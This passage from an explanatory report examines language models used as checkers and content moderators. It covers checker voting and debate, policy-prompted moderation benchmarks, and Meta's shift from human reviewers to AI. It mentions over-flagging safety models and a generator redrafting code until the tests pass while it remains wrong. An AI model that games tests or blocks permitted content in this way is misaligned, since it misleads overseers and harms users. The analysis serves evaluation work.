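The proof requires the draft with the highest approval rate to be a good one. This was true of the sampled drafts, but Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when a model could write an enormous number of different answers. A bad answer that the generator writes once in 1,000 drafts has a 95% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. If the checkers approve it as often as the good answers, adding checkers won't bring the failure rate much below one in 1,000. The tests measured failure rates of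 3% and 16%, so they provide very little evidence about a rate of one in a trillion.

Using a single prompt for each task also hides a problem with sending answers back. The formula assumes that a new draft might be good. Suppose the generator always answers 80 of 100 questions well and the other 20 badly. With no limit on drafts, the system will keep redrafting those 20 until the checkers approve a bad answer, so the failure rate stays at 20% however many checkers it has. With two independent checkers and a limit of three drafts, only about 5 of the 20 questions would get a bad answer, and the other 15 would go to a person.

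The choice of checker matters too. Lu and colleagues calculated a "verifier gain" that was largest with checkers from a different model family. When they tried redrafting until a single checker accepted, the actual improvement closely matched the calculated gain. Watts and Sokol used the generator itself or a closely related model as the checker, although their method would work with any model.

### Showing disagreement instead of voting it away

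A vote reduces several opinions to one verdict, which is necessary if the answer has to go out immediately. But a programmer or editor has time to see where the checkers disagreed.

Mozilla.ai's blog post *The Star Chamber* (2026) describes a code-review tool that sends the same code to Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each model returns its findings in a fixed format that includes the location, category and severity of each fault. The tool groups findings that share a location and category, and sorts them by whether all the models, a majority or only one reported them. It only advises, and the programmer decides what to fix.

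Keeping findings that only one model reported is sensible. In the first run of Song's experiment, a tool that required Claude and GPT-5.4 to agree would have hidden 50 of the 85 planted errors they found between them. But the grouping can go wrong. For example, if one model files a missing time limit under "correctness" and another under "architecture", their agreement will look like two separate opinions.

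The evidence for the tool is one review of its own code. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all reported that secret access keys could end up in error messages, among other problems. According to the post, the consensus and majority findings were all legitimate. But nobody planted errors in the code or counted the errors that all three models missed.

Elsevier, the scientific publisher, has experts settle disagreements between AI checkers. In early 2024, it needed 45 experts for four weeks to compare four AI models. Its article *LLMs as a Jury* (2025, unrelated to the GPQA study with the same main title) describes the method that replaced this process. Two models rate the answers of Elsevier's search tools from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and other qualities, and give reasons. An expert decides if the ratings differ or the question is complex. Otherwise the ratings stand, though experts spot-check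 some of them. Elsevier says this cut the experts' workload by more than 80%.

That figure shows how often the models agreed, and models that share mistakes agree more often. With the two independent checkers from the example, people would settle 22.8 disagreements per 100 answers, and 1.8 bad answers would pass with both checkers' approval. With the checkers that share mistakes, people would settle only 18 disagreements, but 4.2 bad answers would pass. Elsevier's article does not give the error rate in the spot checks, which would show whether the jury is reliable.

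Sending split votes to a person is well supported. In *Minority Sentinel*, Chuan He (2026) had three different models debate questions from six benchmarks. When the models disagreed, the minority was right about one time in four. A small classifier trained on the debate records recognised some of these cases, and 81.2% of its decisions to overturn the majority were correct. Asking an LLM to decide when to overturn the majority did more harm than good.

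### Does debate beat a vote?

In a debate, several models answer separately, read each other's answers, revise their own for one or more rounds and then vote. This should work better than an ordinary vote if a model that is wrong can recognise a better argument, and worse if models abandon correct answers to agree with the others. The Star Chamber has an optional debate mode, which hides which model made each point. Its main argument for debate is that the models often change their positions, but this is only useful if they change from wrong to right.

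*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with simple voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72%, the best form of debate 74% and a simple vote 77%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Voting did better with both models and required fewer answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did about equally well with either method on the two benchmarks tested.

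Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each debater has some belief in each possible answer and raises it whenever another debater gives that answer. If every debater has a 60% chance of being right, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, and its own expected chance of being right stays at 60%. A single debate may move towards or away from the right answer, but the average stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale. The model assumes that debaters count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, so it cannot prove that arguing is useless. But the average accuracy of real debaters also stayed almost flat from round to round.

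A fair comparison of debate and voting should give both methods the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) did this with 23 small models, testing three debaters over three rounds against a vote among nine separate answers. Across four benchmarks, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because every debater has to read what the others wrote.

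Even when teams mixed different models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among the same models (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). The mixed teams did reverse 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers.

Debate can fail to improve accuracy partly because models conform to each other's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared ten copies of a small model debating difficult problems with copies that revised their answers alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate. Debaters adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the final vote discarded a correct answer that at least one debater had given on up to 32% of problems.

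Some results favour debate, but only slightly. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a small average advantage over voting, with many wins and losses that mostly cancel out. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a more elaborate design that mixes models and weights their votes, scored 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority vote. The gap would be three questions if the test was the 198-question version of GPQA, which fits those percentages.

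Most of these experiments had models answer questions, and combining models seems to help even less when they check somebody else's answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether answers were right, given the reference answer. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Every debate scored 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than its strongest member did alone. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" gives debaters little to discuss, and one model's confident mistake can spread to the others.

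There is less evidence on newer models. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and decide whether a given text supported a claim. Compared with a single GPT-5 mini, the panel did between 8.5 points better and 4.4 points worse, depending on the dataset. The panel used a different model from the single judge, so these differences do not measure the effect of debate. The second round of debate added little that was new. Ji also rewrote the debaters' instructions, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version.

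Three copies of one model reading the same text have no new information to exchange. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits from debate when some participants had information that others lacked. If a panel keeps failing on the same items, better evidence would probably help more than another round of debate.

### Checks that software can settle

Ordinary software can often supply that evidence, so one objection to the whole approach is that models don't need to vote on questions a program can settle. A program can check whether a cited article is in the publisher's catalogue or whether a quotation appears in the source. It gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run and does not share the generator's gaps in knowledge. When it makes a mistake, an engineer can find the faulty rule and correct it.

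The objection applies to one of Watts and Sokol's tasks. The roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1 only if p² − 48 = 1, so one line of code can confirm p = 7 and reject p = 5 without any votes. The checkers approved more than a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected more than a quarter of the right ones.

It applies only partly to the password task. A program can block any reply that contains the key "CheeseGator", but it would miss a reply that describes the key as a dairy product combined with a reptile. Another rule could block that hint, but a customer could then ask for a rhyme or a translation. A checker that evaluates the meaning of a reply can recognise hints that nobody listed in advance.

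In the running example, suppose a lookup catches half of the bad answers that one model checker passes, and rejects no good ones. The failure rate falls from 7.7% to 4.0%. The second model with shared mistakes lowers it only to 6.1%, and also rejects a tenth of the good answers that the first one passed. The lookup does better because its mistakes have a different cause from the model checker's.

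But an answer can follow every rule a checking program tests and still be wrong. For example, an article it cites may be real but say the opposite of what the answer claims. Sending answers back makes this problem worse. A generator that keeps redrafting code until the tests pass will sometimes produce code that is wrong in a way the tests don't cover. Lookups can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a misspelled title or an offline catalogue, so it is sometimes better to ask a person than to reject the answer.

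In the tool collection that includes the Star Chamber, automatic validators enforce fixed rules, such as never storing passwords in the code, and block a change until someone fixes the problem. The panel of models then gives its opinion on questions such as whether a design is too complicated, but cannot block anything. The same order suits factual answers. Software first confirms that the source exists and finds the passage, then a model judges whether the passage supports the claim. Several models may still misjudge this together, but they no longer have to rely on memory.

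## Models that moderate by reading a written policy

Some moderation rules, such as a ban on threats, can't be enforced by a lookup the way a ban on links to known scam sites can. Platforms have long relied on human moderators, helped by classifiers, to enforce such rules. A newer method is to give a language model the written rule and the post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule.

### Learning a rule from examples or from its text

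A classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden. The free service described in OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, for instance, detects sexual, hateful or violent text and text that promotes self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common.

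A classifier trained on labelled examples is slow to adapt to policy changes. Suppose a games forum removes posts about cheating software, then decides to allow warnings about it. The classifier will keep removing the warnings until people label new examples and someone retrains it. A language model that receives the policy with every post needs only an extra sentence in the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that this approach also merges the jobs of the policy experts who wrote the guidelines and the engineers who built the systems to enforce them. Previously, the two groups often had little contact.

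### Rewording a policy until the labels match

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed a way for experts to develop a policy with GPT-4. The experts write the policy and label a small set of posts. GPT-4 then labels the same posts using only the policy. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguities in the policy and reword it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI claimed that this method cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

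Search Engine Journal describes an example from OpenAI in which a human reviewer labelled a text as promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 found no violation. GPT-4's explanation helped the reviewer see where the policy was unclear.

An invented case shows the steps in more detail. A neighbourhood forum bans threats, and its policy has the four parts that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends:

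| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it does not. |
| Definitions | A threat is a statement that someone will hurt a person or damage their property. |
| Criteria | 1: the post threatens somebody. 0: the post quotes another person's threat. |
| Examples | 1: "Park here again and I'll smash your windows." 0: "He said he'd smash my windows. Who do I report this to?" |

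Someone posts: "A driver told the parking warden he'd be waiting for her after work. About time." The expert labels it 1 because it approves of a threat against a real person. The model answers 0, with the explanation that the post only quotes another person's threat. That answer is correct under the written policy, which doesn't include the rule the expert used. So the experts change the policy to permit quoting a threat if the user wants to report it, criticise it or get help, and to forbid it if the user approves of the threat. The model should now answer 1.

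The new wording also applies to posts like "'You won't leave this room alive' is the best line in the film", which quotes a threat with approval, so the policy needs an exception for fiction. To find such side effects, the experts have to rerun the whole test set after every change. They also need some labelled posts that they never use for rewording, since a policy adjusted until it works on 50 posts may not work on others.

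Some disagreements come from the model's own mistakes, and rewording the policy to get around them may make the policy worse for human readers. The model's explanation helps identify these disagreements but is not fully reliable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its newer moderation models warns that their written reasoning may contain invented content and may not reflect the policy they received. The user guide advises experts to avoid words such as "usually", state which rule takes priority in a conflict, and have the model send ambiguous posts to a person.

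In a 2023 blog post, OpenAI suggested handling large volumes of content by training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. The smaller model is again a classifier that needs retraining when the rule changes, but nobody has to label thousands of posts by hand.

### OpenAI's open models

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. They are versions of its general-purpose gpt-oss models, further trained to take a policy and a text and return a verdict with reasoning. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. In 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies on risks to teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

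OpenAI's technical report compares the models on one internal test and two public sets of labelled text:

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
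| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look worse than they are because the model receives several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the model's verdict is right under all of them. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 85% of the time on each would score 44%. The extra training raised this score by 14 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, but raised F1 on the public sets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. On those sets, the smaller model did as well as the larger one.

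None of the models in this comparison is a conventional classifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It suggests training one for complex risks where accuracy matters most. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or changing harms, subtle rules that small classifiers handle badly, and rules with few examples to learn from.

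Long policies are also difficult for these models. According to the user guide, early tests suggest that the models work best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 words) and can still give reasonable results at around 10,000 tokens. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in that of Meta, which is replacing human reviewers with language models. A policy as long as Meta's would have to be split up. But putting several policies in one prompt slightly lowers accuracy, so the platform also needs a way to choose which policy to check each post against.

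### Speed and cost against specialised models

The best independent comparison of speed comes from Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*. They gave moderation models and general-purpose models 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless chatbot prompts. The table shows the model that found the most harmful prompts and the two whose detection rates did not differ significantly from its own:

| Model | Type | Harmful prompts found | False positives | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 |
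|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |

Specialised models were typically about five times faster. They were not always cheaper, because cost depends heavily on how a company runs the model. Batch processing cut Qwen3Guard's cost from 12.9 cents to 0.4 cents per thousand prompts.

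These accuracy figures are probably too optimistic for a social network, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts. A model with no false positives on 300 harmless prompts could also still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%, which would mean ten million false alarms on a platform with a billion harmless posts. The general-purpose models all used the same prompt, so the times don't include reading a long platform policy.

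### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues used real posts and a real platform's rules. They took 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They added 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as news media and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The models then judged the posts with the full policy in their prompt. The results for the random posts were:

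| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so these scores depend on very few posts. The percentages are consistent with 24 violations, of which Gemini found 16 and Bluesky's mixture of classifiers and human moderators found 3. With so few violations, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%. The four models could easily rank differently in a larger sample, but the gap between Gemini and Bluesky is too large to be due to chance.

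Whether Bluesky should switch to Gemini, which had the higher F1, depends partly on what happens to flagged posts. On the same reading of the percentages, Gemini wrongly flagged 13 permitted posts and Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none. A platform that deletes every flagged post may accept missing more violations to avoid deleting permitted posts, while one that has people review flagged posts can tolerate Gemini's false positives.

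The researchers judged 34.6% of the unlabelled lookalikes to be violations that Bluesky had missed. Gemini found 87% of these violations, with 80% precision. Bluesky scores zero on this set because the researchers picked only posts that it hadn't labelled. None of the four models flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations.

Models trained specifically for safety did much worse here than in Waibl and colleagues' test. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to check chatbot conversations, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own categories, and it flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, its F1 rose to 0.24, well below the 0.44 of the general-purpose model it was built from. Specialised training apparently helps a model on the kind of text it covers but can make it less accurate on other text.

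In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests moderation of text, images and other media, general-purpose models with no moderation training took two of the top three places. Size mattered. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 32.3, while one with 311 billion scored 91.9. *Omni-UBench* also warns that a model can get a high safety score by flagging almost everything. Shieldstral, another safety model in the Bluesky test, had a similar problem. It found 96% of the harmful random posts, but it flagged 34% of all the random posts, and only 7% of the posts it flagged were harmful.

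The reference labels in the Bluesky test are open to dispute. The researchers who made them were not expert moderators and saw each post without the surrounding conversation. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the models worked partly from those of Hive, the company whose classifiers Bluesky uses. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, two of the researchers compared the verdicts and agreed on which was better only 40% of the time. Some of the models' errors are therefore probably reasonable readings of a vague rule.

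### Whether a new wording changes the verdict

A model that follows a written policy should change its verdicts when the meaning of a rule changes, but not when only the wording does. Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether a model does this. If a new rule changes the correct verdict on 20 of 100 posts, a model that still applies the old rule perfectly will score 80% on the new one.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this by having four models judge the same texts under three separate rules. The rules forbid strongly offensive language, hostile intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. A joke full of swearing might break only the rule on language, while a politely worded call to drive a family out of town might break only the rule on intent.

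The models relied too much on the comments' wording. On 20,000 public comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations of the language rule, but so many of its flags were wrong that its accuracy was 63%. It caught only 33% of the violations of the intent rule, and its accuracy there was 91% mainly because most comments don't break that rule. The models had the most trouble telling the rules on intent and instructions apart, and often gave the same verdict when the two required different ones.

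Results varied between datasets. GPT-5.2 caught 90% of the violations of the intent rule on OpenAI's own moderation set. The correct answers are also uncertain because they depend on another model's judgment. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as hostility and practical detail, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. People checked only a sample. If GPT-4.1 misjudges hostile intent, a model that judges it correctly will lose marks.

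Majumdar and colleagues tested a different kind of change, adding explanations and detailed rules to a bare list of forbidden categories. The additions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, yet 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same. Both results can hold because most posts are plainly harmless under any version of the policy. If a model's flags fall from 8% of posts to 4%, 96% of its decisions are unchanged, but half of the posts it would have flagged are no longer flagged. A platform that wants to know how much a rewording matters should count changes among the flagged posts.

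Bluesky's full policy is several times as long as the user guide recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the added detail still helped. The best length probably depends on the model and on whether the extra text contains exceptions that the model would otherwise miss.

*Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small differences in a policy's wording or layout can also change decisions about the same post. It proposes instead deciding each new post by a vote among the labels of similar past cases, and updating those labels when the rule changes. Majumdar and colleagues tried a simpler use of past cases by putting ten typical examples of each violation in the prompt. Gemini's F1 of 0.59 was almost the same as with the written policy, but the method cost 2.7 times as much. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt is too unstable to rely on without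 thorough testing and other safeguards.

### Moderation in other languages

OpenAI's report tests gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general-knowledge questions in a chat, which does not show how well it applies a policy. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested that directly in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. They started from questions by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and other models wrote chatbot conversations that kept or broke the rules. F1 fell sharply outside English:

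| Language of the policy | Language of the conversation | 20b model | 120b model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| English | African language | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| African language | African language | 78.3% | 52.0% |

Translating the policy made both models worse, so a platform that uses them should probably keep the policy in English even when the posts are in another language. With the translated policy, the larger model scored below the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, which reached 64.6%. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns, but the smaller model improved with the same kind of training.

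Some of the loss may be due to the translations, which Google Translate produced. An automatic score was used to filter out the worst, and native speakers checked 20 samples in each of four languages. The error rate also varied by language, averaging 24% across the models in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja when both texts were translated.

*SingGuard* (2026) shows how such a decline can affect users. On a set of real toxic prompts in several languages, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 97% but a recall of only 45%, meaning that nearly everything it flagged was toxic but it missed more than half of the toxic prompts. The test comes from the developers of a competing model, who had an interest in showing weak results for GPT-5.1. A moderator that performed this way would protect speakers of some languages much less than others, and an audit of the posts it removed would find almost no mistakes.

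### Rare violations and a second look

Precision depends strongly on prevalence, the share of posts that break the rules. Among the random Bluesky posts, 27 in a thousand broke the rules. Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the permitted posts, and its precision was 55%. If only one post in a thousand broke the rules, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 5%.

Having a language model read everything is also slow and expensive. Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy. At that speed, a billion posts would take one copy of Gemma 39 years, or about 14,000 copies one day. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini judge 4,000 posts. At that rate, a billion posts would cost up to about $12 million.

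A two-stage design reduces both problems. A small, fast classifier scans every post, and a slower language model reads only the suspicious ones. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers find the relevant content and Safety Reasoner checks it against a detailed policy. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if the model finds a problem. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some recent launches.

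Suppose that one million of a billion posts break the rules. The classifier flags 90% of those posts and 0.5% of the permitted ones. The language model upholds 90% of the correct flags. The last two rows show what happens if it also upholds 5% or 40% of the false ones.

| | Violations | Permitted posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900,000 | 4,995,000 | 15% |
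| Upheld, with 5% of false flags | 810,000 | 249,750 | 76% |
| Upheld, with 40% of false flags | 810,000 | 1,998,000 | 29% |

Permitted posts outnumber violations 999 to 1, so even with an error rate of 0.5%, more than five in six of the classifier's flags are wrong. The language model has to read only 5.9 million posts, or 0.6% of the total. At Gemini's price that would cost about $72,000 instead of $12 million.

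Reviewing the flags improves precision but lowers recall. The classifier misses 100,000 violations, which the language model never receives, and the language model dismisses another 90,000 that the classifier had caught, so overall recall is 81%. This is why OpenAI chooses classifiers with high recall for the initial scan. If the classifier caught 98% of violations but wrongly flagged 2% of permitted posts, overall recall would rise to 88%. The language model would then have to read 21 million posts, and if it upheld 5% of the false flags, precision would fall to 47%.

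The difference between 76% and 29% comes entirely from correlated errors. A classifier that has learned to react to violent words will flag a boxing fan's comment that the champion "murdered" his opponent. A language model checking the flag will dismiss it if the model interprets the comment as being about sports, but will uphold it if the model also reacts mainly to the words, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' test often did.

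OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of training a small model on GPT-4's labels could make this worse. If GPT-4 wrongly labels boxing comments as threats, the small model will learn to flag them, and GPT-4 will uphold the flags when it reviews them. The two models would agree very often, which might look like evidence that the system works. Having people label at least part of the training data would reduce this risk. Using a reviewing model from a different family would also help, although models from different companies share many errors too.

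A platform can measure the overlap between the two models' mistakes with fairly little work by having people review a random sample of 1,000 flagged posts. The reviewers would find about 847 false flags. The language model would uphold about 42 of them if it repeats 5% of the classifier's mistakes, and about 339 if it repeats 40%. OpenAI's published description of its own system doesn't include a figure for this overlap.

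Finding out how many violations the classifier misses takes far more work. Only about one in 9,900 of the posts it doesn't flag breaks a rule, so a person would have to read nearly 10,000 of them, on average, to find one missed violation.

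## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has used automated systems for years to find spam and abuse, and has paid outside companies to review posts by hand. Since January 2025, it has given more and more of the manual review to language models. Most available figures on how well the models do this come from Meta itself.

### From second opinion to first decision

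Meta said it was removing too many harmless posts. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would rely more on users to report less serious violations. It also said that it had begun using language models for a second opinion before some removals.

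A model in this role can only cancel a removal, so it raises precision at some cost in recall, as in OpenAI's two-stage design.

By May 2025 Meta was also using language models to remove posts from human review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but if a model wrongly clears a post, no reviewer sees it. Meta added that in further tests the models were beginning to do better than people in some policy areas, which it did not name.

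Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Language models were one of several possible causes. Meta had also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required stronger evidence before others could remove a post, and in some cases added several layers of review.

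SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, objects that part of the improvement came from looking for fewer violations. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day and 15% of those removals are wrong, the middle of Meta's estimate for December 2024. If mistakes then fall by 75% while the share of removals that are correct rises from 85% to 90%, the platform removes only about 375 posts a day. Its mistakes drop from 150 to about 37, but its correct removals also drop, from 850 to about 340.

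Meta's real numbers may be quite different, but its own reports give the objection some support. Meta acted on less content across a range of policy areas in early 2025. In the second quarter, violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook, and Meta attributed the rise to changes it had made to reduce mistakes.

### One removal in ten and one post in a thousand

Meta published its first worldwide precision figures in December 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content.

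Both statements can be true because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. Suppose users publish a million posts, and the platform removes 5,000 of them, including 500 that broke no rule:

share of removals that were wrong = 500 / 5,000 = 10%

share of all posts wrongly removed = 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05%

The smaller figure is low mostly because Meta removes less than 1% of all content. A platform that removed only 1,000 of the million posts, and was wrong about 900 of them, would still have wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. The figure also averages over everything people publish, including holiday photographs that no system would flag. A journalist who often writes about armed groups faces a much higher risk of wrongful removal than the average user.

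*Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or more than half a million a day combined. These figures are consistent with Meta's percentages. At 90% precision on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, they imply about 365 million and 125 million total removals, which is plausible because Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter.

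A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If the number doubled for three days, the total for the quarter would rise by about 3%. A fault in an automated system can affect every post it handles until somebody notices, not just the posts that one tired reviewer reads.

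None of these figures counts the violations that Meta missed.

### The conditions Meta set in March 2026

In its December 2025 report, Meta said it would move to more advanced models over the next few years and need less human review for work that is easy to automate. In one test, the newest language models had outperformed both its automated systems and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

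Meta (2026) announced the wider change on 19 March, with results from several early tests:

| Problem | Result that Meta reported | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scams to obtain login details | 5,000 attempts a day found that no review team had caught | Attempts missed, and harmless messages blocked |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations found as by review teams, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | How often the review teams were wrong |
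| Celebrity impersonation | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Impersonators that nobody reported |
| Scams and other serious violations in ads | 7% fewer views of such ads | Honest ads blocked |

The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and false alarms. Suppose the review teams correctly removed 80 posts and wrongly removed 20. A model that found twice as many violations, with a mistake rate of 8% instead of 20%, would correctly remove 160 posts and wrongly remove about 14.

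A different strength of the impersonation result is that it relies on user reports, so Meta's reviewers and models did not have to decide what counted as a success. But reports could also fall because users had stopped bothering to make them.

Some of the improvement probably comes from giving the models more information than a reviewer would normally piece together. In one of Meta's examples, somebody logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A person might reasonably dismiss each of these actions on its own, but together they suggested that the account had been stolen. In another example, the model detected a sports shop's real logo on a site with unusually low prices and a suspicious address.

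Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages. This does not show that the systems are equally accurate in each language. Abdullahi and colleagues found that models trained to apply written policies were much less accurate in African languages than in English.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company will let AI make the first decision only when the technology has consistently done better than existing systems "in all of our tests". Before that, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. After deployment, it tracks accuracy and watches for unexpected changes.

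Meta's own choices affect how hard this condition is to meet. It selects the test posts and the reviewers whose verdicts serve as the standard, and it decides how large an advantage is enough. The condition is also easier to meet where the "existing systems" are poor. If reviewers handle a language badly because Meta employs too few people who speak it, a model could outperform them and still make many mistakes.

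People still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most consequential decisions. Meta's examples are reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta has promised a human decision only for appeals over accounts. Meta has also introduced an AI support assistant that explains why a post was removed and helps the user track the appeal. A user could therefore lose a post and appeal the removal without ever dealing with a person.

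Meta said at the same time that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers.

### Half of the review requests

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

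Models were handling half of Meta's review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in December 2025 that it was still testing the more advanced models, unless the count includes posts that earlier models had cleared from the queues. Half of the requests may also be less than half of the work, because many user reports concern posts that plainly break no rule, and these are the easiest to hand over. Moving from half to 90% would bring in harder posts, so good results on the first half do not guarantee good results on the rest.

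The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that these sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the models were better. The first to lose work were employees of outside firms whose contracts Meta did not renew.

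Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to its own Muse Spark. The spread of scores in the Bluesky test suggests that results for one model may not carry over to another, even with the same policy. Meta would therefore have to repeat with Muse Spark any test it had run with Gemini.

Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and had too little oversight. They said the models removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that Meta lacked adequate performance measures. heise online reports that Meta rejected the criticism.

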